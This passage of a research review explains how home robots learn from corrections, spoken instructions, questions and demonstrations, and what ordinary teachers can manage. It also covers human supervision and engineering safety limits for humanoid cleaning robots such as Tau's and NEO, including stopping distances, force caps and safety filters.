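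3. **Mask.** It goes through the list and removes features that no longer matter, such as distance from the bowl.

In the mug's reward function, $c$ was 1 when the mug passed over the laptop. After the second edit, $c$ is 1 when the mug passes over any electronic device. With $w=1$ and a detour of 0.4 m, the robot will now go round a phone, although nobody has taught it about phones.

One sentence doesn't always produce all three edits. In a sequence the researchers designed for the arm, the owner asks it to go near the bowl, then warns it about her laptop, and later tells it to ignore the bowl. Next, a phone lies so close to the laptop that avoiding one means avoiding both. She is satisfied, but this doesn't show whether she cares about the phone, just as a demonstration on a clear table wouldn't. Only when the laptop is gone does the arm carry coffee over the phone. She says "Don't spill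 on my phone too", and FLEX widens the feature to electronics.

The program that calculates a feature can also have unintended effects. The sample code that FLEX gives the language model averages the penalty over all matching objects. In the mug example, the penalty for crossing the laptop is 1 if it is the only device on the table. With three other devices there, the penalty for crossing only the laptop falls to 0.25, which is less than the 0.4 m detour. Unless the robot re-estimated the weight, it would then carry coffee over the laptop.

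### How well FLEX worked, and where the physical robot came in

The first test used a simulated robot on a nine-by-nine grid. In each of seven scenarios, the robot began with a list of features that was wrong in a known way and received a sentence such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove". A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst.

| Edits the scenario required | FLEX | Can only add | Can only mask | Same language model, one free-form request |
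|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's own three edits, so methods with only one kind of edit were bound to do poorly. The last column is the fairer comparison, and it suggests that breaking the problem into steps helps. But in 105 separate trials of each step, adding went wrong in 8.6%, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

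The second test used a simulated seven-joint arm that carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, and a bowling ball past fragile objects. Each sequence included five corrections. FLEX learned the intended behaviour after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse with more corrections because they accumulated irrelevant features.

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then typed corrections in their own words. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for doing the task, understanding their intent and leaving other behaviour alone. Compared with the mask-only method, only the difference in understanding intent was significant. FLEX also had the highest ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences could be due to chance. As in Losey and colleagues' study of pushes, the researchers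 chose the preferences and showed participants the desired path, so participants did not have to work out their own preferences.

The participants watched a simulated arm on a screen rather than a physical one, because some of the other methods made it move erratically. The researchers used a physical arm only to record an expert's demonstrations. They later combined these demonstrations with the participants' sentences on a computer, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence.

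### The reason for a correction, and how far it reaches

FLEX's scene description lists the laptop as rectangular, metal and electronic, and the phone as lightweight, metal and electronic. If an owner pushes the mug away from the laptop, she may care about that laptop, rectangular things, metal things or electronics. A second push, away from the phone, rules out the first two, but she could still care about either metal things or electronics. If the robot wrongly chose metal, it would also keep coffee away from spoons. Rankings are ambiguous in the same way, because choosing the better of two trips doesn't show what made it better. The word "spill" would suggest that she is worried about liquid damage, and therefore about electronics.

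Much of that inference comes from the language model's general knowledge, which a robot can also use to interpret other teaching signals. *GIFT* (2026) infers a person's intent from demonstrations and uses it to decide which new objects the robot should treat like familiar ones. Across four tabletop tasks and more than 50 new objects, it outperformed methods that compare objects' appearance or descriptions. A robot that can tell the mug is full might likewise infer why its owner pushed it away from a laptop. A verbal explanation should help most when a stranger would not guess the owner's reason.

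FLEX is weakest with those reasons. It relies on the language model's common sense, which FLEX's developers say works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. If the owner keeps her coffee on an electric mug warmer, a robot that has widened "laptop" to "electronics" will avoid the place where the mug belongs. *GIFT* has a related weakness, because language models vary unpredictably in how broadly they state an intent, and the system proceeds even when the inferred intent is uncertain.

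Words are also poor at conveying amounts. FLEX uses a sentence to identify which features matter, but not how much they matter, so "stay even further away from the laptop" does not change the feature's weight. Pushing the robot conveys the amount directly. *RoboPrompt* (2026) argues more generally that language often gives weak control over fine movement.

### Words the robot cannot place, and words it ignores

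FLEX's language model received the objects and their properties as text, but a robot in a home has to find "the laptop" in its camera image. Relative descriptions are harder still. When Kwon and colleagues asked for "the back bowl", meaning the one nearest the robot, the policy took the one on the left. It interpreted such phrases by the layout of the picture instead of the table, so a correction like "go round the back" could easily send the mug the wrong way.

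In other cases the words hardly affect the movement. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of trials over 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the model could usually tell what to do from the image alone.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed that shortcut in *RoboFollow* by training nine models on simulated scenes in which several tasks were possible. They then tested the models with swapped objects, new instructions made from familiar words, or both. The table shows how often π0.5, the best of the nine on average, chose the right object, route or action, as a percentage averaged over the steps of a task.

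| Kind of instruction | As in training | Objects swapped | Words recombined | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations ("to the left of") | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Object properties and actions | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Waypoints and final orientation | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Order, negation and conditions | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 22.9 |

The model did use the words, since its overall average fell from 55.7 to 12.3 when Guo and colleagues gave it blank instructions. But it seems to have learned whole instructions better than the meanings of their parts. The tasks in the third row are the closest to telling the arm which way to carry the mug, and none of the nine models completed more than 2% of them when the words were recombined.

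Corrections fared no better in a test by Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*. They collected simulated failures from five models, had another model write a correction for each from the video, and reran the attempt with that correction. For three general models, the correction rescued 12.8% of failures, and a version with its meaning reversed rescued 11.8%. For two models designed to follow instructions, the figures were 6.8% and 3.4%. None of the five models did significantly better with the right correction than with the reversed one. Retrying without a correction rescued more failures than either, 28.2% for the general models and 11.2% for the other two, perhaps partly because only those retries used new random numbers.

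Park and colleagues blame the training data, in which one sentence usually covers a whole episode. When they retrained the models with a separate sentence for each part of the movement, the robots moved in the stated direction in about 84% of cases, compared with 53% for models retrained on the original sentences and 50% by chance. The new sentences did not reliably raise task success, and the retrained models failed at requests unlike those sentences, such as grasping a carrot by its green end. In another task, an invisible barrier blocked one side of the carrot and the robot was told which side was open. In every successful attempt, the gripper passed over the barrier. An owner who says "go round the left, the table wobbles on the right" is also asking the robot to act on something it can't see.

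Both tests were narrow. Guo and colleagues did the final training of their models on 75 simulated tasks, and Park and colleagues tested only short pick-and-place tasks with one type of robot. *π0.7* (2026) presents a newer general model whose training prompts describe how a task is done as well as its goal, and reports that the model follows varied instructions in places that were not in its training data. If independent tests confirm this, much of this weakness will have come from the training data, as those who favour larger datasets would expect.

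### Robots that ask

When an instruction is unclear, the robot can ask instead of guessing. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) gives the example of a user saying "Give me the mug" when several mugs are in view. Its system asks the user questions until only one interpretation is left before it starts to move.

The robot first has to notice that it is unsure. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) credits KnowNo, a 2023 method, with giving planners a calibrated way to do this. KnowNo uses a language model to assign a probability to each possible next step and keeps the steps above a threshold. If three mugs get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2, two mugs remain, so the robot asks. The developer sets the threshold using past examples so that the right answer stays on the list in, say, 90% of cases. That figure is an average and holds only if new situations resemble the examples,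 so in an unfamiliar kitchen the robot could still confidently misread "the back bowl" and act without asking.

A question can also be unnecessary or badly chosen. With the method in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, the robot looks from other viewpoints before asking, because seeing a mug hidden behind a jug may make the question unnecessary. In *Take That for Me* (2025), the robot tries to work out which out-of-view object a person means by "that", and asks only if it fails. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, choose questions that both separate the candidates and are easy to answer. For example, more owners can say whether they want the blue mug than whether they want the 300 ml one. A confusing question leads to wrong answers and then to more questions.

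These questions are about which object the person means. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot knows which object but not how far the rule extends, and FLEX leaves that to the language model. *GIFT* proposes asking the user further questions as future work. If a robot asked "Only the laptop, or anything electronic?", the user might answer "anything except the mug warmer", an exception the robot could not have inferred from common sense.

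## How well ordinary people teach, and at what cost

Most of the people who corrected robots in the takeover experiments were operators who knew the equipment. An owner starts without that experience and has to decide when the robot has learned enough, with no researcher to tell her what to check.

### Laypeople teach a racing car

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) left that decision to 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Each person taught a simulated racing car to drive round a track as fast as possible. Half could only give demonstrations, by driving the car with a gamepad, and an ordinary neural network learned from these by behaviour cloning. The other half could also type instructions, such as "Stay within the grey track". A language model turned the instructions into a short program with adjustable numbers, and training fitted the numbers to the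 person's driving. For example, the program might steer according to the car's distance from the middle of the road, while the demonstrations determined how sharply.

Participants could test their car as often as they liked and stop when they were satisfied. On the practised track, the two groups' cars ended up about equally fast, averaging 51.5 and 49.6 on the study's scale. The group that gave instructions needed 44% less demonstration data, and its cars were 8 to 11 points faster on new tracks, after awkward starts and when the software disturbed the controls.

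Both groups stopped teaching when their cars had reached about the same level of performance on the track they could see. The demonstration-only cars were weaker mainly in conditions their teachers had little reason to test. People who gave instructions rated their cars more highly on the practised track, although normal laps there were no faster. They did not rate them significantly more highly on new tracks, where the cars were better. An owner who judges her robot by how it crosses her own table could make the same mistake.

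Participants improved as teachers. Each newly trained car was on average 1.2 points faster than the one before. Some people also learned from the car's written summary of its strategy. For example, after one summary used "border" for a measure of how sharp a corner was, the participant typed that the car should accelerate when "border<0.4".

Teaching with instructions took 36 minutes on average, compared with 28 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The method can't yet learn to outperform its teacher. If someone types "go fast" but drives slowly, the program learns that slow speed as "fast". The car received exact track positions instead of camera images. Before the analysis, Zhu and colleagues removed one participant whose car was slower than one that only steered left. Excluding outliers is normal practice, but a manufacturer could not exclude users who teach poorly.

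### Moving the arm by hand, joystick or gesture

With a physical robot, the teacher also has to produce the movement. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing so. Eight people recorded the same tasks by guiding the arm by hand, by steering it with a joystick, and by moving a hand in the air while a sensor tracked it. The robot then replayed each recording at least three times. The table gives the share of successful replays and the average length of a demonstration.

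| Way of teaching | Put a peg in a bowl | Touch a point with a probe | Wrap a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 88.0%, 17 s | 83.0%, 20 s | 58.1%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99.2%, 26 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 53.1%, 65 s |
| Gestures | 92.7%, 38 s | 72.2%, 42 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

The methods differ more clearly in time than in success. Each method produced only 16 recordings of the peg task, so one faulty recording lowers the success rate by about six percentage points, and the joystick had about two more successful recordings than hand guidance. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the mental demand of hand guidance at 1.7 and of the joystick at 3.9. They all found hand guidance easiest, though two preferred gestures overall.

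With the cable, even the best method failed in about four out of ten replays, although the robot was only repeating recorded motions under the same conditions. Most failures came from slipped grasps and poor alignment, and few came from misunderstanding the task. A policy trained to copy such recordings would be learning from faulty examples, which is a problem even before it is used in unfamiliar situations.

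Guiding a robot by hand is easy only compared with other ways of moving it. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024), 24 people made a drawing both with a virtual marker and by guiding a robot arm, and found the marker significantly less work. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which an unfamiliar remote-control device made laypeople four to seven times slower at a daily task. The oldest participant in either study of arm guidance was 40, so neither shows how an 80-year-old with a weak grip would manage.

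### When people step in, and when they let a mistake pass

Correcting a robot takes less manual skill than demonstrating a task, but more judgement. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm during 64 attempts at putting coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm whenever they saw fit, and they believed that it was learning from them. It was actually following a script that, without help, would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the rest.

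Participants trusted the poor robot and watched the good one closely, the reverse of what the researchers expected. They let 11.3% of the poor robot's failures pass, compared with 2.8% of the good robot's. They also corrected 9.8% of the good robot's successes, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. When the robots moved in a predictable or easily readable way, participants stepped in earlier with the good robot than with the poor one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt.

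This matters for methods that treat silence as approval, as Chisari and colleagues' does. In 64 attempts, the poor robot would fail 48 times, and people would stay silent about roughly five of those failures and nearly all of the 16 successes. About a quarter of the attempts they seemed to approve would therefore be failures. For the good robot, the same calculation gives about 1%. Wang and colleagues report 4% for the poor robot and 7% for the good one, and they advise learning researchers to trust silence less when the robot is good. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the other rates they report.

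The result also suggests that the meaning of a correction changes as a robot improves. In the robot's first week, an owner may push its arm only when the mug is about to hit the laptop. Three months later, she may push it for passing 2 cm closer to the laptop than usual. A robot that interprets both pushes the same way could wrongly conclude that she worries more about her laptop, when she only expects more of the robot.

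Misses became less common in the second half of the session, so over 64 attempts practice outweighed any tiredness. But these participants expected to earn more for successful attempts, and had nothing else to do. If a robot makes ten one-minute trips a day, an owner who has to watch them all will spend about 61 hours a year, or about three if the robot calls her for only one trip in twenty. Nobody in these studies taught a robot for months, so they provide little evidence of how long people keep up the effort at home.

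### Wrong ideas about what the robot has learned

Silence can also be deliberate. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) asked 34 people recruited online how they would help two robots learning by trial and error, one cleaning a floor and the other pushing medication across a table. The participants watched videos of the robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. Some would have left the robot alone so that it could explore, and others because it seemed to have mastered the task. One had run out of ideas.

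Many of the 204 answers described help that ordinary teaching interfaces don't accept, such as giving the robot a map, fitting it with a gripper or removing some vases from the room. Such help would often be sensible, and an owner whose robot keeps failing at a cluttered table might do better to clear the table. The participants never taught a robot, so their answers show what came to mind, not how they would behave with a real one. Hilpert and colleagues argue that this freed the participants from working around a robot's limitations.

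Real teachers have to guess from a robot's behavior what it has learned. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies from the reference list of Baraka and colleagues' position paper, so their sample is selective. In some of these studies, scripted movements or a shifting gaze were enough to convince people that a robot was learning, and they exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for it even though it retained nothing.

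When a robot learns only after the lesson, its teachers see no change, so they tend to repeat demonstrations it already has. In one reviewed study, the robot moved to a different starting position between demonstrations. This led people to value variety more and give more varied demonstrations, although the robot had learned nothing in the meantime. In another study, a robot that learned during the session and requested particular demonstrations received fewer redundant ones and made teaching less mentally demanding.

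This creates a conflict between what the teacher needs and what produces a better policy. Wu and colleagues got better results by retraining from scratch on the finished dataset than by updating the policy after each correction. But an owner who corrects the mug's path at breakfast and sees the same mistake at lunch may conclude that the robot ignored her. If the robot will retrain overnight, telling her so might prevent that misunderstanding.

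### Telling the teacher what is missing

People sometimes contradict themselves because their attention shifts while their preferences stay the same. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, represent this by giving each feature its own consistency value, $\beta_l$, in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,[\phi_l(B)-\phi_l(A)]\big)}.$$

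Here $\phi_l(A)$ is the amount of feature $l$ in trip A, and $w_l$ is its weight. If the person ignores a feature, its $\beta_l$ is 0 and the feature doesn't affect her answer.

The careful owner described earlier minds passing a child on the detour as much as crossing her laptop. With $\beta = 2$ for everything, she picks the detour 31% of the time. If she thinks only of the laptop, she picks it 88% of the time, and if she thinks only of the child, 12%. A robot that assumes she is paying full attention would infer different preferences in each case, even though hers are the same.

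Merker and colleagues infer from the pattern in a person's demonstrations which features she neglected. For instance, someone who concentrates on keeping a mug upright may pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot keeps its estimates for the features she showed reliably, discards its estimate for the neglected feature, and sets the weights of irrelevant objects, such as an apple, close to zero. The question with the highest expected information gain is then usually about distance from people. The robot also tells her what it is unsure about and asks her to concentrate on it.

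Twelve people tested this with simulated trips, answering ten questions per task. Correcting the robot's starting estimate and explaining the questions each brought the learned reward significantly closer to the intended one, and doing both helped more than expected from their separate gains. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the workload. However, participants did not significantly prefer having explanations, and one liked balancing the features without help instead of concentrating on one. The researchers told the robot which feature the teaching had neglected, so the study avoided one source of error.

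An answer about a single feature also cannot show how the owner would trade it off against another. If she thinks only about keeping the mug away from people, she cannot show how close to her laptop it may go to avoid them. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations rose over the first few questions and then fell. A robot should therefore ask narrow questions first and broader ones later, though Merker and colleagues leave the timing to future work.

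A robot can also show what it has learned by attempting the task. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, people's workload tended to be lower when the arm first carried the mug based on what it had learned, but the evidence was not conclusive and workload was low in every condition.

### Why simulated teachers mislead

Developers often test teaching methods on simulated teachers, because software can answer thousands of questions overnight. The software usually makes its choices with the same formula that the robot uses to interpret them. Its preferences are also exactly defined and depend only on features the robot already considers, and it makes no mistakes from inattention.

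In the earlier question about the laptop and the detour without the child, suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for a careful and a careless owner. With a simulated careful owner with $\beta=2$, it needs about 7 independent answers on average to reach 95% confidence. With a real owner who has the same preference but answers two questions in five at random because she is also cooking, it needs about 13. The simulation would have underestimated the number of answers she has to give by almost half.

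Simulated teachers can make a method look better or worse than it is. The method that Losey and colleagues designed for clumsy pushes helped a simulated teacher much more clearly than it helped twelve real people. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, adding explanations to standard questions eventually left the robot worse off, although explanations helped real people on average. The simulated people already weighed every feature correctly, so an explanation could only narrow their answers.

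Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* that realism is a poor guide to how useful a human model is for training. This casts doubt on the remedy of making the simulated people more lifelike, for which Hilpert and colleagues propose their findings as a basis. Jiang's team built eight models of motorway drivers and six of a person handing over an object, trained robot policies with each model, and tested every policy with models fitted to recordings of other people.

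None of the usual measures of realism reliably identified the best model to train with. The least useful handover model scored best on the Fréchet distance, which compares the overall pattern of simulated and recorded movements, in all 14 versions of the test. On the motorway, policies trained among simulated drivers that crashed in about half of their runs often performed well among careful drivers, possibly because they had trained in harder conditions. Difficulty alone was not enough, since policies trained among drivers that moved at random performed poorly.

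These models represented people who work beside the robot, not people who teach it, and all the tests were run in simulation. Still, the results give developers of simulated teachers reason for caution. Even if a simulated owner pushes and answers like the owners in recordings, developers have to check that a robot it has taught does what real owners want.

### Comparing signals by effort, skill and information

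A ranking provides at most one bit, but a demonstration can provide more because the person chooses among all the paths the arm could take. If she could reliably pick out one path from 1,000 equally likely ones, her demonstration would provide about 10 bits. It would take at least 21 answers to the question about two laptops to provide as much, since each yields 0.47 bits. The demonstration's advantage shrinks if she can't make the arm follow the path she has in mind.

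| Signal | Effort | Skill needed | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm by hand | Quick, but physical | Reaching the arm and controlling its posture | Up to a complete path |
| Steering with a joystick | Light, but slow and mentally demanding | Dividing a movement into separate commands | Up to a complete path, distorted by awkward controls |
| Correction | A push or takeover, plus the time spent watching | Noticing the fault early enough | A remedy for one fault |
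| Ranking | Watching two trips | Recognising the better one | At most one bit |
| "Good" or "bad" | Watching one trip | Applying a steady standard | At most one bit, often with an unclear meaning |
| Sentence | A few seconds | Knowing what matters and naming it | Which features matter, but rarely how much |

Few studies measure these burdens on the same task. Merker and colleagues compared the workload of their 12 participants with that of 12 other people who had guided a real robot arm through the mug task. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for rankings and 31.7 for hand guidance. Overall workload was 17.4 for rankings and 24.2 for hand guidance, but this difference could be due to chance and nearly disappeared when physical demand was excluded. Choosing between trips therefore takes less physical effort, but there is little evidence that it takes less mental effort. The comparison does not cover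 how much each robot learned.

Mehta and Losey compared learning, but they gave each robot six signals regardless of type, and six rankings are much less work than six demonstrations. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) compares two kinds of rating, and reports that asking people how much progress the robot has made provides information that a score from 0 to 100 doesn't. A 2021 survey by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, noted that researchers had said little about how types of interaction compare. None of the newer studies here fills that gap, because none had the same people use every signal in the table on one task while measuring both their effort and what the robot learned. We therefore can't yet tell from these results how many rankings an owner should give instead of one demonstration.

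### When two people teach the same robot

In the studies of laypeople above, each participant taught alone. At home, a careful owner ($w=1$) may share the arm with a careless one ($w=0$). Suppose the arm learns from pushes as Losey and colleagues' robot did, with a step size of 0.5, and starts at $w=0$. The careful owner pushes the mug away from her laptop, which raises the estimate to 0.5, so the arm takes the detour on the next trip. That trip is for the careless owner, who pushes the arm back to the direct path, which lowers the estimate to 0. If they keep taking turns, each has to correct the arm every time because it has just learned the other's preference.

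The robot could instead keep one estimate and choose the path with the best total score. For these two people, the detour scores −2.8 and the direct path −3.0, so the robot would take the detour. With three careless people and one careful one, the direct path wins with −5.0 against −5.6, much as it did when a company fitted one $w$ to mostly careless owners. Averaging the four values of $w$ gives 0.25 and the same result. But averaging lets people get their way by exaggerating. If the careful person pushed hard enough to make her $w$ look like 2, the average would rise to 0.5 and the arm would take the detour.

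Personalised policies allow a separate estimate for each user, so users no longer pull a shared estimate in different directions, but the robot can still make the wrong choice. When the careless man orders coffee, the robot would follow his preference and carry the coffee over her laptop. It would be fairer to let the person who bears the risk decide. The robot should then keep liquids away from her laptop on everybody's trips, and apply his preference for faster delivery only to his own.

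Whether a correction should apply to other people depends on what it is about. Everyone benefits if someone shows the robot arm a better grip on the mug or says that the table wobbles, but if she wants the handle facing left, only her own mugs should arrive that way. The robot can't tell from a push alone which kind of correction it is, or even who gave it, so it may need to recognise the person and ask whether the change is just for her.

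Other people's preferences can still be a useful starting point for estimating a guest's. Suppose the residents' habits lead the robot to start with a probability of 0.8, rather than 0.5, that a guest is careful. If the guest chooses the detour once, that probability rises to 0.91 instead of 0.71. But the higher starting point also makes the robot slower to recognize a careless guest. After he chooses the direct path once, the robot's estimate that he is careful is still 0.57, so he has to choose it again before the robot rates him as more likely careless than careful.

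## What teaching does for physical safety and what it cannot do

The humanoid robots that began cleaning private homes in 2026 work under the supervision of a person who can steer them, correct them and shut them down. These services therefore show what human teachers can contribute to safety outside a laboratory.

### Who watches the robots now in homes

Tau Robotics, a start-up, began sending humanoid robots to clean homes in San Francisco in late July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. The robots cleaned more than 50 homes in about the first month (Min, 2026). By early November the company had done a couple hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). The robot stands 1.32 m tall and weighs about 35 kg, as Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει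 σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»* reports.

A remote operator in virtual-reality goggles watches every visit through the cameras of Tau's robot and takes over when the software gets stuck. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said the robot doesn't know where to vacuum and humans mostly direct it. His co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl later said it can vacuum and mop without human help, but many jobs, such as making beds, still need an operator.

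Cameras on the robot's head and wrists record the whole visit. The Gadgeteer (2026) reports that Tau stores the video, depth measurements, the robot's own readings and every movement the operator commands, and trains its AI on them. A customer can have the recordings deleted, but menow.fr's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients* notes that this doesn't undo their influence on a model already trained on them.

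Tau keeps the robot's microphones off, which protects privacy but means the operator can't hear a child running down the hall. Tau's terms require an adult to stay home throughout the session and let anyone present ask for it to stop. But if that adult shouts "stop", the operator won't hear it through the robot.

1X makes the other well-known home robot, NEO. In April 2026, 1X (2026) announced that its Californian factory was in full production and that it planned to ship the first robots to customers that year. NEO is supposed to do basic chores by itself. For anything harder, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee steers it remotely. The employee can see and hear the home, and the robot's ears light up blue during the session, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* adds that each session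 helps train the model behind NEO, and that 1X doesn't allow NEO to cook at first.

The owner is therefore responsible for supervising NEO when it works by itself. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* quotes 1X telling users to "remain attentive during operation", especially near children, vulnerable people and pets. But it also notes that 1X's own video shows an owner leaving home while the robot cleans.

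Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look. He said they can fall over, and may thrash and hit someone while trying to get up. Their grippers can also pinch a person who tries to lift them. He would not want one near a child or baby. Koch replied that Tau's technicians watch to keep people and robots apart, and can trigger a safety mode in which the robot lies down on the floor.

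The technicians need working equipment to do this. On the *MIT Technology Review* reporter's first visit, the robot stalled repeatedly, which Weinzierl blamed on heat shutting down the remote controller's equipment. On a second visit, the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping. A Tesla robot collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

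### Stopping harm, preventing a repeat and finding new hazards

Suppose a robot is carrying hot coffee when a toddler walks into its path. An operator can protect the toddler by stopping the robot. If she does nothing else, the robot may make the same mistake again, because an emergency stop doesn't show it what it should have done.

If she steers the mug around the toddler instead, the recording can become training data, like the takeovers described earlier. Retraining on it may then make a repeat less likely on every robot the company runs. But retraining comes too late to protect the first child, and it helps only in situations that the retrained policy treats as similar.

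She may also notice a hazard that nobody had thought to list. For instance, the robot may have put the mug on a tablecloth whose hanging edge the toddler can reach. The company can add this to its tests, tell the robot to use a bare surface, or forbid hot drinks on tables with cloths. An engineer can act on such a report without waiting for enough examples to train a policy. Koch told CBS News that Tau is "not entirely sure" where its robot's limits are, so these reports should be valuable.

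Baraka and colleagues treat operator intervention and retraining together when they promise safer robots, but each needs separate evidence. A company has to count how often operators intervene in time, and compare how often the same error occurs before and after retraining.

There is a good argument for having a person present while a robot practises, because the person can warn it before it does damage. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot learning purely by trial and error can learn that an action is destructive only by trying that action or a similar one. But they also call the human labour required for complex real-world tasks prohibitive. They hope robots that ask questions and explain themselves will reduce it, but they propose this as a research programme and report no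 test of it.

### Half a metre in one second

Most people expect a supervisor to stop harm as it happens, but physics severely limits their ability to do so. If a robot's hand moves at 0.5 m/s and the supervisor takes one second to notice a danger and press a button, the hand travels 0.5 m before it begins to slow down. Delays in the video link add to this distance.

The person in danger is usually moving too. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the hand, $v_h$ the speed of the person walking towards it, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the rate at which the hand brakes. The gap needed to avoid contact is

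$$S = v_h\left(t_r+\frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r t_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}.$$

Safety engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If the hand brakes at 2 m/s², a supervisor who reacts in one second needs a gap of about 2.6 m. A sensor that triggers the brakes in 0.1 seconds needs about 0.7 m. The industrial version of this calculation adds allowances for sensing errors, so real gaps have to be larger.

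Few kitchens have 2.6 m to spare, but a supervisor can still prevent accidents there by anticipating them, for example by pausing the robot when a child appears at the door. People are good at this when they are paying attention and can see the door. The 1.5-second preview in Jiang and colleagues' takeover experiments also helps, but it would leave a supervisor who takes one second to react with at most half a second left, and it doesn't show where the child will be.

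Falls leave a person even less time to react. A rigid pole of the Tau robot's height that starts to topple at an angle of five degrees reaches the floor in about 1.1 seconds. If the robot's centre of mass drops half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules, as much as a 5 kg bag of flour dropped from 3.5 m. A robot can try to catch itself with a quick step, but it has to do so without waiting for a person.

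### Limits that hold whatever the robot has learned

Protection against fast events therefore has to be automatic, and it should work even when the learned policy is wrong. The simplest protection is a speed cap. Halving the speed of the robot's hand to 0.25 m/s halves the distance it covers during any reaction time and cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

Engineers also limit the force a robot can exert. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, limits pressing force to 140 newtons on a hand or finger and 65 newtons on the face. These limits are based on adults, so they are not a safe guide for a baby. According to SlashGear, NEO can lift 70 kg, which takes almost 690 newtons, more than ten times the limit for the face. SlashGear reports that the robot's synthetic tendons limit the force it can exert by accident, but gives no figure.

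A safety filter is software that checks each action the policy proposes and changes it if necessary. Gu and colleagues describe three designs. With masking, the policy may choose only from actions the filter has approved. With replacement, the filter exchanges a dangerous action for a safe one, such as braking. With projection, it selects the permitted action closest to what the policy wanted:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s)} \lVert a' - \pi(s)\rVert^2,$$

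where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's choice and $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of permitted actions in situation $s$.

Suppose the filter must keep the robot's hand out of a zone around a sitting child. It reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². When the hand is 5 cm from the zone, the filter lets it approach at up to 0.29 m/s, the highest speed from which it can still stop in time. At 1 cm, the limit falls to 0.08 m/s. If the policy outputs 0.5 m/s, the filter slows the hand as it gets closer, regardless of what people have taught the robot about carrying mugs.

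The calculation is useful only if the filter has the child's location. If a chair hides her from the cameras, the filter will let the hand move at full speed. Filters also need a model of how the robot moves. Gu and colleagues note that one method with a safety guarantee requires either an accurate model of the robot or perfect control of its movements, which may prevent its use in the real world.

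Speed and force limits also don't address many of the dangers in a home. A robot can touch a child's arm with a force of 5 newtons, well within every limit above, and still scald her with the coffee it is holding. The filter would need information about how full the mug is, how hot the liquid is and whether the person is a child. A human teacher can point out such facts, and an engineer can turn some of them into permanent rules, such as requiring a lid on every hot drink.

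Protective stops raise another problem for robots on two legs. An industrial arm can usually brake and hold its position, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright. A person interviewed in Scientific American points out that it falls if it loses power, and prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base, which are much easier to make safe. Tau's safety mode has to lower the robot to the floor in a controlled way, and that movement can itself go wrong, particularly if the child is beside the robot.

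### When the teaching makes a robot dangerous

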